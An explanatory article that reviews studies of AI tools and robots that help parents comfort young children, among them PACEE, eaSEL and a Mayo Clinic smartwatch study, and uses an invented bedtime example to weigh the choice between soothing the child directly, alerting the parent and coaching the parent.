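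Li and colleagues asked the families about engagement and trust but did not measure whether anyone became calmer. They also did not put the families under stress, though they plan to use frustrating tasks in a later study.

The first version ran on local computers because data protection rules barred the researchers from uploading the families' speech directly to web services. The second version used cloud services, partly because they were faster. Parents who want such a robot at home might have to choose between quick replies and keeping family arguments private.

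### Advice on the parent's screen

*PACEE* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that advises the parent and is not meant to talk with the child. It is for families with children aged 3 to 6. Children this age have strong feelings but often can't explain them.

The parent chooses a situation, such as performing on stage, and talks about it with the child in five steps adapted from the work of the American psychologist John Gottman. They recall or imagine the situation, name the feeling, respond with empathy, reflect on the feeling and look for a solution. PACEE transcribes the conversation and displays suggestions, such as asking for more detail when the child gives a one-word answer. It can also generate a picture of the situation or suggest a sentence when the parent is stuck. Afterwards, it gives feedback on how the parent handled each step and updates a profile of the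 child's emotional development.

Sixteen Chinese families tried PACEE during a single two-hour laboratory visit. Each pair had one conversation with PACEE and another with Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, which they used with an on-screen guide to the same five steps. The table shows the averages for each conversation.

| Measure | With Doubao | With PACEE |
|---|---|---|
| Length in minutes | 9.3 | 14.9 |
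| Parent's words | 994 | 1,597 |
| Child's words | 165 | 370 |
| Parent's emotion words | 70 | 111 |
| Child's emotion words | 10 | 19 |

All five differences were statistically significant. The children's share of the words rose from about 14% to 19%, which is encouraging. But emotion words made up about 6% of what children said with Doubao and 5% with PACEE. The children talked more overall without focusing more on feelings, so Mei and colleagues go too far when they suggest that PACEE encouraged them to express emotions more openly.

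Parents found that PACEE took less effort and was less frustrating than the chatbot, but their confidence in themselves as parents did not change significantly. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown an improvement in parents' coaching skills, although they write in the abstract that PACEE improves parents' "expertise". The conversations were also rehearsals, and a parent who can follow five steps in a quiet room may forget them during a tantrum.

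Some of PACEE's feedback was useful, and made one parent realise that they kept interrupting. Other feedback was more speculative. One parent had assumed that a boy was reluctant to go on stage because he was nervous, but PACEE suggested that he had missed his mother's support. That may have been right, but no expert had checked PACEE's advice.

In *eaSEL*, Shen, King Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to start such conversations from videos that children aged 5 to 8 watch alone. Their app uses a language model to find moments in a video that involve feelings or relationships. It then invites the child to draw something, change the story, describe an experience or act out a scene. The parent later sees the result, with a summary of the video and a suggestion for a conversation. After a cartoon about a cow determined to build a nest, the app suggests that the parent describe a time when they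 kept trying even though others doubted them.

Twenty pairs took part in one 75-minute remote session. Each child watched two videos, did an activity after one of them, and retold both. Emotion-related words made up 5.8% of the different words children used after an activity and 4.0% without one, a small effect (p = .02). Without an activity, the children went straight from watching to retelling, so anything that made them think about the video for longer might have worked just as well.

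The parents thought the app could lead to deeper conversations, but Shen and colleagues did not test this. They decided not to observe any conversations because they thought being watched would affect the families too much. All the parents worked in the technology industry, and many already discussed videos with their children.

Families use both PACEE and eaSEL when nobody is upset. This is sensible because a parent can then read a screen without ignoring a crying child.

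### What stays with the parent

A machine that helps the parent do the soothing avoids several objections to robot nannies. The parent holds the child, so the machine doesn't need arms or warm skin. The child still turns to someone who remembers what happened last week, and if the maker closes, the family loses a source of advice rather than the child's friend. A wrong guess by the machine about why the child is upset also does little harm if the parent knows better and ignores it. Co-regulation in the strict sense is still possible, because it happens between parent and child.

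But children may not treat the machine as a tool for their parents. Both girls in the LEGO study called MiRo-E a friend. Even though PACEE was supposed to stay in the background, 13 of the 16 children drew it as a friendly figure, often a smiling character or a cartoon animal.

Parents may also give their children less support when a machine gives more. In *Effect of Social Robot's Role and Behavior on Parent-Toddler Interaction* (Gvirsman and Gordon, 2024), parents and toddlers played games with a robot. In one game, parents gave their children less emotional support when the robot gave more support. In a second game, parents helped more when the game was structured, while an unstructured version led to more cooperation and more independence in the children.

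Good scaffolding shrinks as a child becomes more capable, but in the first game, the parents did less because the robot was doing more. This may not carry over to soothing, since a parent who sits back while a toddler plays may still hurry to a crying child.

Prompts can also distract a parent. PACEE updated its advice 513 times across the 16 conversations, or about once every 28 seconds. Mei and colleagues did not report how often the parents looked at the screen instead of the child. Some parents worried that relying on the suggested sentences would weaken their ability to talk to their children.

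### A watch that calls the parent

A machine can also alert the parent when to start a conversation with the child, without taking part in it. HealthDay's *Smartwatch cuts tantrums in children with emotional and behavioral disorders* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic study of 50 children aged 3 to 7 with serious behaviour problems. Their families had 12 weekly sessions of parent–child interaction therapy, in which a therapist coaches the parent during play. In one group, the child also wore a smartwatch that monitored signs of stress, such as a rising heart rate, and alerted the parent's phone when a tantrum seemed likely.

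Tantrums lasted 10 minutes on average with the watch and 22 minutes with therapy alone, according to the Miami Herald. The phone also reminded parents how to respond and to stay calm. One mother told The Denver Gazette (2026) that she and her husband could now help their son recover in 5 to 10 minutes, using techniques from the therapy. The watch alerted them when to act, but they had already learned what to do, so an alert might help untrained parents less.

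The result is promising, but the study mainly tested whether families could use the system. Parents knew whether they were getting alerts, which could have affected how they behaved and what they reported. Shorter tantrums also don't show that a child will cope better without the watch. Mayo Clinic plans to improve the system and test it in larger groups.

### A child crying at bedtime

An invented example shows the benefits and drawbacks of each design. Maya, who is four, starts crying ten minutes after lights out because she is afraid of tomorrow's swimming lesson. Her father is washing up downstairs and doesn't know about her fear. A device beside her bed detects her crying.

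The device would answer Maya within seconds, and it could talk to her and offer her a story. She might soon fall asleep, but her father would not find out about the swimming lesson, and she would not get a hug. If this happened every night, he would have fewer chances to learn what frightens her, and she might stop calling for him.

The device could instead message Maya's father. He can hold her while she tells him about the lesson, and he remembers that she swallowed water at the pool last month. He would have to give up part of his evening and work out for himself what to say. If the message came at the first whimper, he would interrupt crying that might have stopped by itself, and Maya would get less practice at settling alone. Waiting a minute or two before sending it would help. An ordinary baby monitor already does most of this, so a more advanced device is worth having only if it detects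 distress that he would otherwise miss.

The third option is to coach Maya's father through an earpiece. Suppose he tells her there is nothing to be afraid of, and she cries harder. The device suggests asking which part of the lesson worries her, and she says she hates putting her face in the water. The main attraction of coaching is that he can ask the same kind of question next time without the earpiece. But he may start waiting for prompts instead of watching her face, and a wrong prompt could make things worse. It would be better for the device to give him one suggestion on the stairs, stay silent while he is with her, and discuss it with him afterwards.

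For most families, the best arrangement is probably for the device to call the parent after a short delay, keep the coaching out of the bedroom, and talk to Maya only when nobody can come soon.

### When the parent can't come, or is the problem

If Maya's father is feeding her baby brother, the device could tell her that and say he will come up afterwards. He should confirm this first, perhaps by tapping a button, because if he didn't come, she would learn not to expect him.

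If Maya's father is at work, the device should call the babysitter. It could also offer a video call with him, though the experiments with video links did not test children who were already crying. *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026) found that contact through a robot could feel intrusive when the robot started it, so Maya or her father should decide whether to make the video call.

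The case is harder when the parent is exhausted. If the device wakes a mother who has just worked a night shift, she may be too tired to comfort Maya. Letting the device respond to Maya on some nights seems reasonable, as it does with a smart crib, provided it notifies the mother in the morning and still wakes her if Maya is ill or keeps crying.

Calling the parent is the wrong choice if Maya is crying because her father has been shouting at her. Coaching might help if he wanted to change. Parents facing allegations of neglect did benefit from ABC, but a trained person helped them. A device he bought and controls will normally report to him. It could also contact a second adult, such as an aunt, but he could remove her as a contact. A device that talked to Maya might then be her only comfort that night, but she would still need an adult outside the home to find out what was happening.
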